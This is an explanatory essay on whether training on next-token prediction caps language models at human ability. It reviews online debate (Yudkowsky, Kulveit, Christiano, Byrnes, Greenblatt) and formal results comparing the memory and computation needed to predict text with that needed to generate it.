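Tom Shlomi replied the same day that prediction is limited in this way only if the text always gives causes before effects, which it often doesn't. A match report, for example, may name the winner before listing the moves. Shlomi argued that a good enough predictor trained on such reports could play at a superhuman level if its context began "This is a game which white/black wins:".

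Chess records suit this idea, because the standard file format puts the result in a header above the moves. How much the header would help depends on a rule of probability known as Bayes' theorem:

p(move | White wins) = p(move) × p(White wins | move) / p(White wins)

Suppose White has three reasonable moves, and an ideal predictor has learned how often people choose each one and how often White goes on to win.

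| Move | Chosen by people | White then wins | Probability after a header announcing a White win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Castling | 60% | 50% | 57% |
| Pawn advance | 38% | 55% | 40% |
| Sacrifice | 2% | 90% | 3.4% |

White wins 52.7% of these games overall, so the header can raise a move's probability by at most a factor of 1/0.527, or 1.9. It makes the best move more likely, but the program would still play the sacrifice only about once in 29 games. Asking for a win therefore gives slightly better human chess.

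The same predictor can do more when an outside program uses its probabilities to choose moves. Dividing each move's probability with the header by its probability without it gives 0.95 for castling, 1.04 for the pawn advance and 1.71 for the sacrifice. Using only predictions of human games, a program that always played the move with the highest ratio would choose the sacrifice, which people find only 2% of the time.

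Such a program still might not beat Stockfish. The winning percentages come from games in which both sides kept playing like people, so a trap that fools people would look good even if no engine would fall for it. The sacrifice might also win often partly because only strong players think of it. In that case, the header is mainly evidence that White is a strong player, and the model's play would move towards that of the best humans without surpassing them.

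Shlomi took the idea much further by imagining training text that described many logic circuits and always gave a circuit's output before the inputs that produced it. A good enough predictor of this text could solve any puzzle whose answer is easy to check, including many that no known method can solve in a reasonable time. Shlomi thought GPT-9 almost certainly couldn't do this, because of the limits of networks and training rather than log loss.

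The next day, titotal answered that there was still a limit once efficiency was considered. Chess engines are far better than the best players, while GPT models with as much computing power were still making illegal moves. A future GPT might beat the best human by recognising what winning games look like, but it would still be matching patterns in human games. That September, Carlini's *Playing chess with large language models* (2023) reported that a newly released OpenAI model was good at chess without having been designed for it. The remark about illegal moves was soon out of date, but the point about efficiency doesn't depend on it. An engine trained to win gets a signal about winning from every game it plays, whereas a predictor gets one only where winning helps to explain what a person did.

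Shlomi's argument applies beyond chess, because writers typically know their goal before they settle on the exact argument or phrasing. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) contrasts this with model training, which assumes that the earlier text is enough to predict each token accurately. When a text states its goal early, a user can prompt a model with that goal. A theorem comes before its proof, so anyone can type a statement that nobody has proved, add the word "Proof", and let the model continue. As with the unsolved alignment problem, the most likely continuation may be the kind of failed attempt that a person would write.

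Rare successes are enough, though, if something can pick them out. Byrnes guesses that a base model would get the difficult proof right once in 1,000 attempts. A program that checked 1,000 attempts would have a 63% chance of finding at least one correct proof. The model learned everything from human text and came nowhere near perfect prediction. If hardly any mathematician could prove the theorem, the program would still do better than almost any person. So human performance doesn't have to limit what people can get from a model, even if the model learned only by imitation and never mastered the hard part of prediction.

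Byrnes argues for a different limit in the 2026 post, saying that language models will never work out things far beyond the human-created data as long as they get their powers mainly from imitation. He grants that they can go a small step past what people have already done, so a model that proved a new theorem would not refute him. He contrasts these small steps with human history, in which people invented language, science and industry with no outside source of training data. In the comments, he imagines sealing millions of language models in a box with a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. He thinks it is fundamentally impossible for today's kind of model to make comparable discoveries there. Errors would build up unless something in the box decided which new ideas were worth keeping, and he argues that this would have to be a process that pursues goals, as reinforcement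 learning does.

A commenter replied that people in the box would invent things, so a perfect imitator of people would too. If language models couldn't, they would be imperfect imitators, which is no evidence that imitation has a limit. Byrnes answered that a language model can imitate a learner called Joe as he is today, and can imitate Joe after a month of studying category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics. But it is not good at imitating how Joe changes over that month, at least not in a way that would carry over to a person learning an entirely different subject. A model trained on the diaries of 1,000 such students would learn category theory and all the usual misconceptions about it, but not how to learn.

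Log loss would also reward a model for learning how people learn. A student's diary entry from the third week depends on what the student understood in the second week and how they deal with confusion, so a model that could work out how people learn would predict the entry better. Byrnes's doubt is therefore about what real networks learn from such text, and the training objective alone can't resolve it.

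## The case that the contrast depends on the predictor's limits

Forecasting that tomorrow's weather will be like today's is easy, but forecasting it perfectly is impossible, so the difficulty depends on how accurate the forecast has to be and what the forecaster has to work with. Within a day of Yudkowsky's essay appearing on the Effective Altruism Forum, two researchers had made much the same objection to its central comparison. They agreed with him that training on human text doesn't limit a model to human ability, but neither thought it meant much to say that the model's task is harder than being a person.

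### A task needs a passing mark

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, begins his reply to *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* by noting that part of a brain's job is to predict the signals that will arrive from the senses, and that this job has no upper limit either. A friend of his analysed data from the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, for the paper that reported the Higgs boson. To predict those data, the friend needed a mental model of a huge number of particle collisions and of the detectors and computers that processed them. Predicting the senses perfectly would take an understanding of everything in the universe that anyone could understand, and Kulveit thinks predicting the internet perfectly would take roughly the same.

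Yudkowsky answered that he had compared the model's task with being an actual human, and that being human is not enough to solve that task. Kulveit called this a type error, a programmer's term for applying an operation to the wrong kind of thing, such as adding a number to a name. Predicting text is a task with no passing score, while being a human is a task only if someone specifies what the human has to do and how well.

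Kulveit therefore tried giving both sides a task and a standard. Paul Christiano, who helped develop reinforcement learning on human ratings, had made two such comparisons the day before, one of which used reproductive success as the human goal.

| The human side | The model's side | Which is harder |
|---|---|---|
| Predict every signal from the eye perfectly | Predict every next word on the internet perfectly | Kulveit: equally hard |
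| Predict those signals well enough to live as a typical person | Predict the next word almost perfectly | Kulveit: the model's side |
| Predict those signals, and do similar things, well enough to live as a typical person | Predict the next word as well as GPT-4 | Kulveit: no clear order |
| Do the human task as well as people do | Predict the next word as well as GPT-4 | Christiano: probably the human side, by a lot |
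| Reproduce almost as successfully as possible | Predict the next word almost perfectly | Christiano: probably the human side |

The model's task is clearly harder only in the second row, which compares a person's everyday competence with a nearly perfect score. Kulveit saw no clear order in the third row because people can usually do the human task but could not match GPT-4 at its task, while GPT-4 would fail the human one. A phone can store a random 50,000-digit number, which no person can remember, but nobody concludes that the phone is more capable.

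Kulveit also argued that people would do badly at GPT-4's task because it covers the writing of all humanity, too broad a range for one mind to handle well. In the same way, one shop assistant would do worse than Amazon's software at recommending products to a hundred million customers, but would probably do better with one customer whose tastes they had studied. If every person on Earth studied one other person and read everything they had written, Kulveit expected that humanity would predict text significantly better than GPT-4 did. GPT-4 also needed far more examples than a person does to learn a pattern.

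### Rock-paper-scissors with a coded answer

Christiano also objected that it wasn't very meaningful to talk about how difficult predicting text is, because a model can keep getting better at the task more or less indefinitely and GPT-4 was nowhere near the limit. A user called antimonyanthony asked why the distance from the limit should matter.

Christiano replied with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which each player sees the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted with RSA, a widely used code. Perfect play requires breaking the code, so in one sense the game is much harder than proving Fermat's last theorem, which took mathematicians more than 350 years. But a player who picks at random still wins a third of the time. If a trained program also wins a third of its games, we can't judge how clever it is from the difficulty of perfect play. Christiano said that in the sense people care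 about, the game is easier than proving the theorem.

The analogy shows that the hardest part of a task tells us only about systems that can do it. But in the coded game there is nothing to gain between guessing and breaking the code, whereas text offers many small gains. In the ammonia example, ordinary medical knowledge helped, and a model that knew a little less would have got some of the benefit. So the objection is a reason not to treat lists of hashes as a measure of what models can do, but it doesn't show that training stops rewarding improvement at some ordinary level.

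### What a limited predictor would bother to learn

Kulveit thinks the most important fact about brains and language models is that their resources are limited. Both have to divide a fixed amount of computation so as to reduce prediction error as much as possible, which he calls cognitive economy.

A predictor with limited capacity would probably gain more from slightly better predictions on every token than from learning to give "mongo" a 20% chance, as Yudkowsky's imagined mind does. Suppose that one training token in a million is invented nonsense like "mongo". Cutting the loss on each such token from 15.6 bits to 2.3 would save about 13,300 bits over a billion tokens, while cutting the loss on every token by a thousandth of a bit would save a million. Kulveit expected that a smart mind with limits would hardly try to model a string that begins "this is a list of random numbers". He placed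 a mind that could predict his own nonsense words among "weird and incomprehensible Gods", and objected that such examples replace a system that is moderately hard to understand with one that nobody can picture.

A commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* added that a model would probably just memorise a truly random passage that appeared several times in its training data, and that there is "a sea of easier sequences" where effort achieves more.

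Kulveit also divides mistakes into random and systematic ones. A mind that could foresee random errors would be like one that could predict lottery numbers. With systematic errors, he says, the simplest way to predict the mistake is often to run the process that produced it. For example, a pupil might always subtract the smaller digit from the larger in each column. A predictor could learn, one at a time, the pupil's answers to all 4,005 problems that subtract one two-digit number from a larger one, or it could apply the pupil's rule, which fits in a sentence and covers them all.

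This weakens Yudkowsky's conclusion about how a predictor would think. The predictor still has to find out which rule this pupil uses, but after that, the pupil's own method takes the least computation to reach the wrong answer. Kulveit claims more generally that limits can push a system either to think as the person would or to predict the person by a method nobody uses.

A predictor's limits also change. In a later comment, Kulveit offered a reader a million dollars to prove P ≠ NP, a famous conjecture in computer science, within five minutes, to show that a large reward for a very hard task doesn't make anyone cleverer. He then wrote that the worrying difference between people and language models is that human brains don't multiply their size every few months. Larger models can make predictions that once took more resources than the improvement in accuracy justified, so more of what Yudkowsky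 describes becomes possible. Cotra and colleagues measured OpenAI's base models and found that loss was still falling in 2026.

The reader who received the million-dollar offer answered that they had at least predicted their own sensory input very well for those five minutes, since they were sitting in a quiet room, and that closing their eyes made it even easier. They argued that the two tasks may be alike in the limit, but not at the ordinary, limited level where people and models work. The joke about closed eyes also points to a real difference, because a person can act to make their senses easier to predict, while a model in pretraining has to predict whatever text comes next.

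*Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs*, a post based mostly on Kulveit's ideas, lists several differences between brains and language models as predictors. Brains act on the world as well as observing it, they learn continuously instead of in one training run, and they seem to have some fixed expectations that work like wants. The post adds that language models do affect the text they will later have to predict, because people publish what the models write and developers train new models on it, but this loop is slow. Kulveit's comparison with the brain is therefore good evidence that a prediction task needn't limit a predictor to human-level ability, but much weaker evidence that two predictors will learn similar things.

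### In order to predict, or by predicting

Christiano agreed that GPT is best thought of as a predictor, and he expected it to think in ways very unlike people and eventually to become much smarter than them. But he asked whether a model does its most useful thinking to work out what a person would say, or does that thinking through the predictions themselves. Log loss doesn't show which is true.

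He proposed a test using news stories. Suppose a report opens with a union and a railway company going into overnight talks to avoid a strike. One can ask the model to predict how the story ends, or ask it to predict the words of a person reasoning step by step about what is likely to happen, and use that person's conclusion as the forecast. If the second method gives better forecasts, the model gets some of its ability from copying steps that people use. Writing out those steps leads the model to good conclusions for the same reasons that thinking them through does for a person.

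Christiano thought each method was better in some ways. A model that predicts the ending directly can use a great deal of knowledge about how news stories go that people lack and nobody has put into words. But he thought imitating human reasoning was generally the most useful way to apply models to economically important work. If so, Yudkowsky could be right about what log loss rewards, and the model's most valuable thinking could still be a copy of ours.

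Better forecasts in this test might come partly from extra computation and not from the human steps, and a careful experiment would need to account for that. Predicting a person's reasoning takes many tokens, and the model makes another pass through its layers for each one, so it gets far more computation than when it answers at once. Christiano mentions this computation only as the one small benefit that copying would still offer a nearly perfect predictor. Such a predictor would otherwise have no use for the human steps, because it would have to be very clever already to predict people so well. But he expected AI to transform the world long before any model came close to that point, so experiments would have to settle the question.

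He also made a smaller concession to Yudkowsky. He thought that even if a model gets much of its ability by copying human thought, it is probably misleading to say the model first picks a person to simulate and then simulates them.

### Good prediction and bad writing

Two months before Yudkowsky's essay, Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, had given a reason why that description fails. In *Two problems with 'Simulators' as a frame*, Greenblatt (2023) explains that a model usually has no single person to simulate. He gave an OpenAI model the opening of a news report from New York in which Senator John McCain has turned up tending bar at a seedy nightclub. A few samples suggested that the model assigned about a 90% probability to the text coming from The Onion, a satirical newspaper. After many more words, the newspaper might be certain, but presumably the staff writer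 and the date still wouldn't be. The model's probabilities for the next word have to average over all those possibilities, so re-running the writer's own process can be only part of predicting the text.

Greenblatt's other point is that a system can predict very well and write very badly. Suppose we add to a model's vocabulary a token that never appears in any text. The altered model gives this token a 1% probability at each step until it appears, lowering the other probabilities slightly to make room, and a 100% probability after that. On real text, this adds −log₂ 0.99, or about 0.015 bits, to the loss on each token, which is tiny compared with the overconfident weather predictor's 0.47 bits of excess loss. But when the model writes, it has a 1% chance at each step of producing the extra token, and after that it produces nothing else. The chance that this happens within 1,000 tokens is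 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or 99.996%.

Log loss also doesn't constrain what the model does after the extra token, because no training text contains that token. Someone could train the model to do anything from that point on without changing its loss.

That example requires a slightly worse loss, but Greenblatt's second example requires no loss beyond what the difficulty of the task already imposes. Suppose that the first 30 tokens of every text are a hash of the next 30, which are random. A person can easily write such a text by choosing the 30 random tokens, computing their hash and putting it first. A predictor has to predict the hash before it sees the random tokens, and it has no practical way to do that or to work out the tokens from the hash. When it writes a text of its own, it produces a random hash followed by a passage that doesn't match. It could easily check for the mismatch and so tell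 its own writing from real text. As in the first example, log loss doesn't restrict what the predictor does after that.

A commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* explained why training wouldn't teach the model the person's trick. A model could privately choose a passage, compute its hash and write the hash first, and its samples would look right. But when predicting a real text, that model would put high probability on the hash of a passage it had made up, and would nearly always be wrong. Spreading its probability evenly over the 16 characters that hashes commonly use gives a loss of only 4 bits per character. Training therefore favours the even spread, even though sampling from it produces hashes that don't match the passages that follow.

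A perfect predictor has no such gap, as Greenblatt points out, because the text it writes follows exactly the same probabilities as the text it learned from. The gap exists only for predictors with limits, which includes every real one. He thought this might be why language models at the time often got stuck repeating themselves in ways that people don't, though he wasn't sure. The examples are artificial and don't suggest that ordinary training would produce an extra token of this kind, but they show that a low loss doesn't guarantee good writing. This makes it harder to infer either ability from the other, because an excellent predictor can still write very badly, and people can write texts that no feasible predictor could foresee.

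### Two readings of "harder than being an actual human"

Yudkowsky replied to Kulveit that he had meant his essay to answer "Nope" to the human-ceiling argument. He agreed that the model's task isn't harder in principle than the tasks people evolved to do, leaving aside how well people do them, and he didn't think he had said it was. A user called BabyBeluga agreed that the reply was needed, having heard skilled Google engineers argue that even enormous networks must stop at human level because people wrote the internet, and having seen them change their minds after hearing the hash example.

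The argument resumed when LessWrong users reviewed the site's posts from 2023. Kulveit wrote that the essay's conclusion was correct but its reasoning was "locally invalid", meaning that one step doesn't follow from the one before. A defender replied that Kulveit had misread the essay as comparing the mathematical properties of two tasks, when its only point was that log loss still rewards improvement once a model is about as capable as a person. Kulveit said he didn't dispute that claim. He objected to two sentences near the end, in which Yudkowsky says that the model's task is harder than being a human and infers that a model would probably not think like one.

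The first of those sentences can be read in two ways. It could compare two tasks, meaning that predicting text is harder than whatever task human brains face. Kulveit argues against this claim, and Yudkowsky agrees that it is false. Or it could compare a task with a level of ability, meaning that someone as capable as a human would still not predict text as well as possible. When a commenter spelled out this second reading, Yudkowsky confirmed that he meant it.

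The second reading makes the sentence true and is enough to defeat the first premise of the human-ceiling argument. But the same commenter noted that this reading applies to practically every task, including chess and calculating the digits of pi. A person can always get better at those while still thinking like a person. So on this reading, the word "harder" doesn't support the inference about how a model thinks. Any support would have to come from the claim that the tasks are different.

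Another reviewer made that point and accused the essay of a motte-and-bailey, which means making a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. The reviewer preferred Nardo's *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?*, which argues against the ceiling without comparing the two tasks. They also thought the question mattered less and less in practice, because by 2024 developers were training models on much more than human text.

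Yudkowsky's essay does argue from a difference between the writer and the model, using the example of a rap battle that a person can spend an hour drafting and a model can't. (Kulveit remarked that people can also improvise a rap battle.) That argument depends on how much computation the model gets for each token. Kulveit complained that the essay should have based its conclusion on facts like that from the beginning.

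### What the name describes

The reviewer similarly complained that the essay's title describes what language models are, while the essay mostly shows what their training task is. In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, Scott Alexander uses this distinction against the opposite view, that a language model is "just" a next-token predictor and so can't really think.

Alexander's comparison with evolution has several levels. For people, evolution is the outermost. Genes couldn't specify a native language or a mother's face, so evolution produced brains that learn. According to predictive coding, a theory that he says neuroscientists increasingly accept, brains do much of this learning by predicting the next piece of sensory input and adjusting when they are wrong. For a language model, AI companies take the place of evolution, and next-token prediction takes the place of predictive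 coding. What the learner acquires is a further level down. A child learns to add partly because only addition correctly predicts what the teacher will say after "three plus three is", but a child doing a sum isn't predicting the teacher.

Alexander argues that a person is also a predictor at the level where a language model is a next-token predictor, and that a model may be doing arithmetic at the level where a person does arithmetic. The argument counts equally against Yudkowsky's inference from the training task to alien thinking, since the name of the task doesn't describe the mechanism in either case. Alexander grants that the match between the brain's learning and the model's is close but not exact, and that the two may use different algorithms, some importantly different, because they learned from different prediction tasks.

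### Where the three positions part

Some of the disagreement comes from reading "harder" in different ways, and the rest is about facts. Everyone quoted so far could accept that log loss keeps rewarding improvement beyond human ability, and that this doesn't matter much until a model is somewhere near that level.

One question is whether anyone can prove that predicting text is harder than producing it. Yudkowsky's examples of hashes and prime factors suggest that it is for a predictor with limited time. Kulveit accepts that some predictions are that hard, so a proof would matter most if it made clear how much computation the predictor has and whether the result applies to anything like ordinary writing.

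The doctor in Yudkowsky's example knows the patient's ammonia level, and Yudkowsky's argument depends on models actually inferring such hidden facts from clues in the context. Someone who thinks imitation is enough would expect a useful model to rarely need these inferences. On Kulveit's view, models should make them when a clue takes little computation to use and saves many bits, and rarely for things like the next nonsense word.

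Mistakes are a stricter test, because a model that could only predict the right answers would fail it. To pass, a model must give high probability to the specific wrong answer the writer is about to give, and do so only when the mistake has a cause the model could have learned.

The last question is how a model makes its predictions. Yudkowsky expects methods unlike a person's, while Byrnes expects a model that learns human behaviour to learn human habits of thought too. Kulveit expected models at GPT-4's level to use a mixture of clever methods, some discovered because they helped to predict people, and others picked up from text in which people had already used them.

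## What is proved about producing text and predicting it

Several theorems compare the memory or computation needed to produce text with that needed to predict it. The writers in these theorems are machines simple enough to analyse completely. The most common is the hidden Markov model, which is always in one of a fixed set of states. At each step it writes a token and then either moves to another state or stays put, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. The tokens appear in the text, but the states are hidden.

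### A writer with three states

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) uses an example called Zero-One-Random, a machine that writes a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and repeats. Its text might begin 0 1 1 0 1 0 0 1 1. The machine is in state S0 when it is about to write the 0, S1 when it is about to write the 1, and SR when it is about to write the random bit. The writer doesn't have to infer its own state, because the state is part of the machine.

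A predictor that starts reading at an arbitrary point does need clues. Its belief state at the start is one third for each possibility, and it updates this with every token:

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

Here η is the list of probabilities for the states, and x is the token that just appeared. T⁽ˣ⁾ is a table giving, for each state, the probability that the machine writes x and moves to each possible next state. Multiplying by **1**, a column of ones, adds up the entries, and dividing by that sum makes the new probabilities add up to one.

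Suppose the first token is 0. A writer in S0 always writes 0 and then moves to S1, which contributes 1/3 to S1. A writer in S1 never writes 0 and contributes nothing. A writer in SR writes 0 half the time and then moves to S0, which contributes 1/6 to S0. The total is 1/2, and dividing by it gives a probability of 2/3 that the writer is now in S1 and 1/3 that it is in S0.

If the first token is 1, the same steps give 2/3 for SR and 1/3 for S0. If a 0 follows, SR and S0 each contribute 1/3, so the predictor gives S1 and S0 probability 1/2 each. Repeating the calculation for every possible text gives the full list.

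| Text so far | S0 | S1 | SR | Probability that the next token is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 11 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 00 or 100 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 01 or 101 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

The predictor needs seven belief states to follow a writer that has three states. Two tokens are enough to determine the writer's state two-thirds of the time, and three tokens are always enough. From then on, the predictor moves through the bottom three rows in step with the writer.

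The search adds log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits to the predictor's total log loss, which is the information needed to pick out one state from three. Someone who knew the state from the start would lose 1 bit on each random token and nothing on the others, an average of a third of a bit per token. The predictor loses 1 bit on the first token and, on average, 0.92 on the second, 0.67 on the third and a third of a bit on each later one. Yudkowsky's problem of working out exactly who is talking is an informal version of the same inference.

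### Memory

With Zero-One-Random, the predictor's extra burden disappears once it has worked out its place in the repeating pattern, but with some other writers the burden remains. In *Prediction and Generation of Binary Markov Processes*, Ruebeck, James and colleagues (2017) introduce the subject with a mouse running from a fox. They ask whether the mouse, which has to generate a path, could need fewer resources than the fox, which has to predict it.

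The main example is a coin that is slightly more likely to repeat its last result than to change. Suppose each bit differs from the one before it 45% of the time. A predictor has to remember the last bit, because that determines whether the next bit is 0 with probability 0.55 or 0.45. Zeros and ones are equally common, so this takes 1 bit of memory.

A generator can use less memory than a predictor. One design, the Löhr model, repeats the last bit with a probability of 10% and otherwise flips a fair coin, so the new bit differs from the last one 90% × 50% = 45% of the time. The machine has three states, "write 0", "write 1" and "flip", and spends 5%, 5% and 90% of its time in them. In the "flip" state, it doesn't need to store the last bit. The entropy of the distribution over states, which is the measure of memory here, is 0.57 bits.

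Ruebeck and colleagues then found the smallest possible generator, which has two states. It always writes 0 in one state, and in the other, the mixed state, it writes 1 with a probability of 55% and 0 otherwise. After a 1 it always goes to the mixed state, and after a 0 it goes to the always-0 state 18% of the time. It is in the always-0 state for only one step in 11, so its memory is about 0.44 bits.

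The same formulas give the figures for other coins. The last column is how much remembering the previous bit lowers the predictor's log loss per bit.

| Chance that a bit differs from the last | Memory to predict | Memory of the three-state generator | Memory of the smallest generator | Loss saved per bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1 bit | 0.92 bits | 0.65 bits | 0.029 bits |
| 45% | 1 bit | 0.57 bits | 0.44 bits | 0.007 bits |
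| 49% | 1 bit | 0.16 bits | 0.14 bits | 0.0003 bits |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The gap in memory is widest when the coin is almost fair. At 49%, the predictor still needs a full bit of memory because the two probabilities it has to tell apart still differ, while the generator rarely needs to remember anything. At exactly 50%, neither needs any memory.

A machine that predicts perfectly can also generate, so the smallest predictor never needs less memory than the smallest generator. Ruebeck and colleagues' comparison therefore supports the claim that predicting is at least as hard as producing, though only in terms of memory.

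This doesn't mean the predictor has to be cleverer, since even a light switch can store the last bit. The fractions of a bit are averages that apply when the states of many such machines are stored together. A single machine with two states needs a whole bit of storage whether it predicts or generates. At 49%, remembering the last bit improves predictions so little that a predictor with limited capacity would do better to use the memory for something else, much as Kulveit's argument about cognitive economy suggests.

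The theorem also compares the smallest machine for each task, and a person has far more memory than the smallest machine that could produce their writing. A predictor of shopping lists, for example, might need more memory than the smallest machine that could write them, and still need far less than a person has.

### Belief states inside trained networks

An ideal predictor tracks a belief state, but a network trained on log loss is given only tokens. Shai and colleagues tested whether such a network learns to represent belief states. They trained small transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, on text from hidden Markov models. Each transformer had four layers, represented each position in the text with 64 numbers, and processed at most ten tokens at a time.

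After training, they gave a network every possible context and recorded the numbers inside it. They knew the hidden Markov model, so they could calculate the correct belief state for each context. They then used linear regression to look for weighted sums of the recorded numbers that would reproduce the probabilities in that belief state.

One of their writers, Mess3, has three states and three letters. It usually stays in the same state, and each state has its own most likely letter, which Mess3 writes about 77% of the time in that state. No letter proves which state Mess3 is in, so the predictor never becomes certain. Each belief state can be plotted as a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty, and the points form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. Shai and colleagues found the same fractal in a flat slice of the network's 64-dimensional space.

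A regression with 64 numbers to combine might produce the pattern by chance, so they ran several controls. The pattern was absent at the start of training, emerged gradually, and became more accurate as the log loss fell. A regression fitted to 20% of the data still worked on the other 80%. When they shuffled which belief state went with which context and refitted the regression, it put every point near the centre of the triangle.

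A second writer produced two random bits and then a third that was 1 if the two differed and 0 if they matched. This process, called random-random-XOR, has five hidden states and 36 belief states. Many of the belief states give the same probabilities for the next token, so the process can be used to test whether a network keeps only the information needed to predict that token.

Shai and colleagues measured how far apart the network placed each pair of belief states. These distances closely matched the distances between the correct belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match), but matched the differences in next-token probabilities much less closely (R² = 0.31). The network represented differences between belief states that had no effect on the next token.

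Zero-One-Random shows why this helps. The next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1 before any text is seen, after "10", and after "01". But the token after next is certain to be 0 only in the last case. A predictor that treated all three cases alike would predict the next token just as well but do worse on the one after.

The network doesn't need these differences when it produces its probabilities. In the random-random-XOR network, the belief states were missing from every single layer, including the final one, and appeared only when Shai and colleagues combined all the layers. Hong (2026) shows mathematically in *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* that a summary of the context can be enough to predict the next token perfectly without being enough to predict the rest of the text. If a model updates such a summary repeatedly without reading real tokens, its errors can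 keep growing.

A successful regression shows that the information is in the network, but not how the network calculates it. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, studied this calculation in one-layer transformers trained on writers like Mess3. The update formula works through the text in order, with each belief depending on the one before. Attention instead processes all the earlier tokens at once and adds up a separate contribution from each.

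Piotrowski and colleagues found that attention starts from the belief state before any text and adds a correction for each token, calculated as if that token were the only one seen. Tokens further back count for less. In one network, their corrections are multiplied by 0.55 for each step back. Because the sum ignores how the tokens combine, it differs from the correct belief state and forms a different fractal, which the researchers could predict from their equations. The next part of the layer then turns this sum into something very close to the correct belief state.

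So these networks reach roughly the right answer by a method that suits their own architecture and differs from the writer's, since the writer never has to infer anything. This is a small example of what Yudkowsky expected, a predictor whose inner workings differ from those of its source. The source here is a machine that cycles through three states, though, so a predictor has very little to copy.

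These experiments were much simpler than language modeling. The writers had three to five states and two or three tokens, while a language model's vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens. For natural language, the full belief state would need more dimensions than the network has, so the network could hold only a compressed version, and nobody can calculate the correct belief state to check it against. The result also depends on training, since a transformer built by hand predicts random-random-XOR perfectly without holding the belief states in a form that a linear regression can find.

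### Producing a text and giving its probability

When a writer has three states, a predictor can update its probabilities for them with a few multiplications. But a writer that secretly flips 100 coins before it starts has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, about 10³⁰, and no predictor could list a probability for each. Predicting such a writer would require a method that avoids this list, and one may not exist.

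In *On the Learnability of Discrete Distributions*, Kearns, Mansour and colleagues (1994) distinguished generators from evaluators. A generator turns random bits into texts, producing each with the same probability as the source. An evaluator takes a text and returns the probability that the source would produce it. An exact predictor is also an evaluator, because multiplying its next-token probabilities together gives the probability of the whole text.

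A writer can be easy to run even when the probability of its output is very hard to calculate. One such writer flips coins out of sight and prints a row of symbols, each of which is 1 if at least one of up to three particular coins came up heads, and 0 otherwise. Finding the exact probability of a given row can be as hard as counting the solutions of a large logic puzzle, and nobody knows a way to do that which stays practical as the puzzles grow.

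For example, take three coins and two conditions: coin 1 or coin 2 must be heads, and coin 2 or coin 3 must be heads. Five of the eight ways the coins can land meet both conditions. Kearns and colleagues' construction adds three more coins that switch conditions on and off, which contribute a factor of 1/8. The probability of the matching row is then 1/8 × 5/8 = 5/64, and anyone who could calculate it could work out that there are five solutions. Listing every case is easy with three coins, but with 100 coins there are about 10³⁰ cases. The writer still only has to flip the coins and look at how they land.

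Kearns and colleagues also proved that a computer can learn to imitate this writer exactly from samples of its output. A symbol that depends on k coins is 0 with probability 1/2ᵏ, so counting how often it is 0 gives the number of coins behind it. Similar counts for groups of symbols show which coins they share. A learner can therefore produce perfect text of this kind but have no practical way to calculate how probable a given piece of it is.

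Learning to predict a writer can be hard even when the writer is easy to predict once one knows how it works. Kearns and colleagues proved this for probabilistic finite automata, which are closely related to hidden Markov models. No efficient method can learn an evaluator for all of them from samples, assuming that a well-known problem about learning from noisy data is as hard as it seems. Learning to produce can also be hard. Xiao (2010), in *Learning to create is as hard as learning to appreciate*, proved that if some things are hard to learn to classify, then some things are hard to learn to generate.

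Log loss doesn't require exact probabilities, though, and a good approximation would be nearly as useful. Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021) proved in *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* that some sources rule out approximation too. In their main example, each text is a logic puzzle followed by one of its solutions. Checking a finished text is easy, but to give the right probability to the first symbol of the solution, a model has to determine whether any solution begins with that symbol, which can be as hard as solving the puzzle.

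Under a standard conjecture about the difficulty of such puzzles, no model whose size and running time grow polynomially with the length of the text can get all the next-symbol probabilities right, even to within a constant factor. This holds however much data and computation went into training the model. Another theorem covers sources that give every text a nonzero probability.

The puzzle example compares predicting with checking, but Lin and colleagues also have a result in which the writing itself is easy. The writer makes private notes first and publishes only what it writes afterward. For example, it might choose a solution, build a puzzle that the solution fits, and print only the puzzle. To decide whether this writer could have produced a given puzzle, a reader has to decide whether the puzzle has a solution. The author of the rap battle who starts from the final insult has the same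 advantage, since the finished verse doesn't show the order in which it was written.

The notes have to come before the text, because notes made afterwards give the writer no extra power. Lin and colleagues point out that a language model can also make such notes, by writing out an analysis before its next visible token. Many chatbots now do this before they answer.

These theorems concern worst cases, and a model could fail on a few very hard puzzles with little effect on its average loss. Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026), in *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression*, proved a result about the average. They assume, as most of cryptography does, that one-way functions exist, which are calculations that are easy to do and hard to undo. Under that assumption, there is a source that a computer can easily run for which every efficient next-token predictor has an excess loss that grows at least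 in proportion to the length of the text. The average excess per token therefore does not approach zero as the text gets longer.

A text made of many blocks like Greenblatt's hashed passages shows how this can happen. Suppose each block has 30 characters of hash followed by the 30 random characters that produced it, at 4 bits a character. The hash adds no information of its own, so a predictor with unlimited computing power would lose 120 bits per block. A practical predictor loses 4 bits on each of the 60 characters, or 240 bits. Its excess loss is 2 bits per character, however long the text is.

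The same example shows that good compression doesn't guarantee good prediction. Someone who has the whole text can compress it to the minimum 120 bits per block by storing only the passages and recalculating the hashes. Mazor and colleagues proved that compression and prediction are equivalent, to within 2 bits per text, if the compressed versions must sort in the same dictionary order as the originals. If one-way functions didn't exist, even in a weakened form, an efficient compressor for such a source could always be turned into a next-token predictor that is nearly as good.

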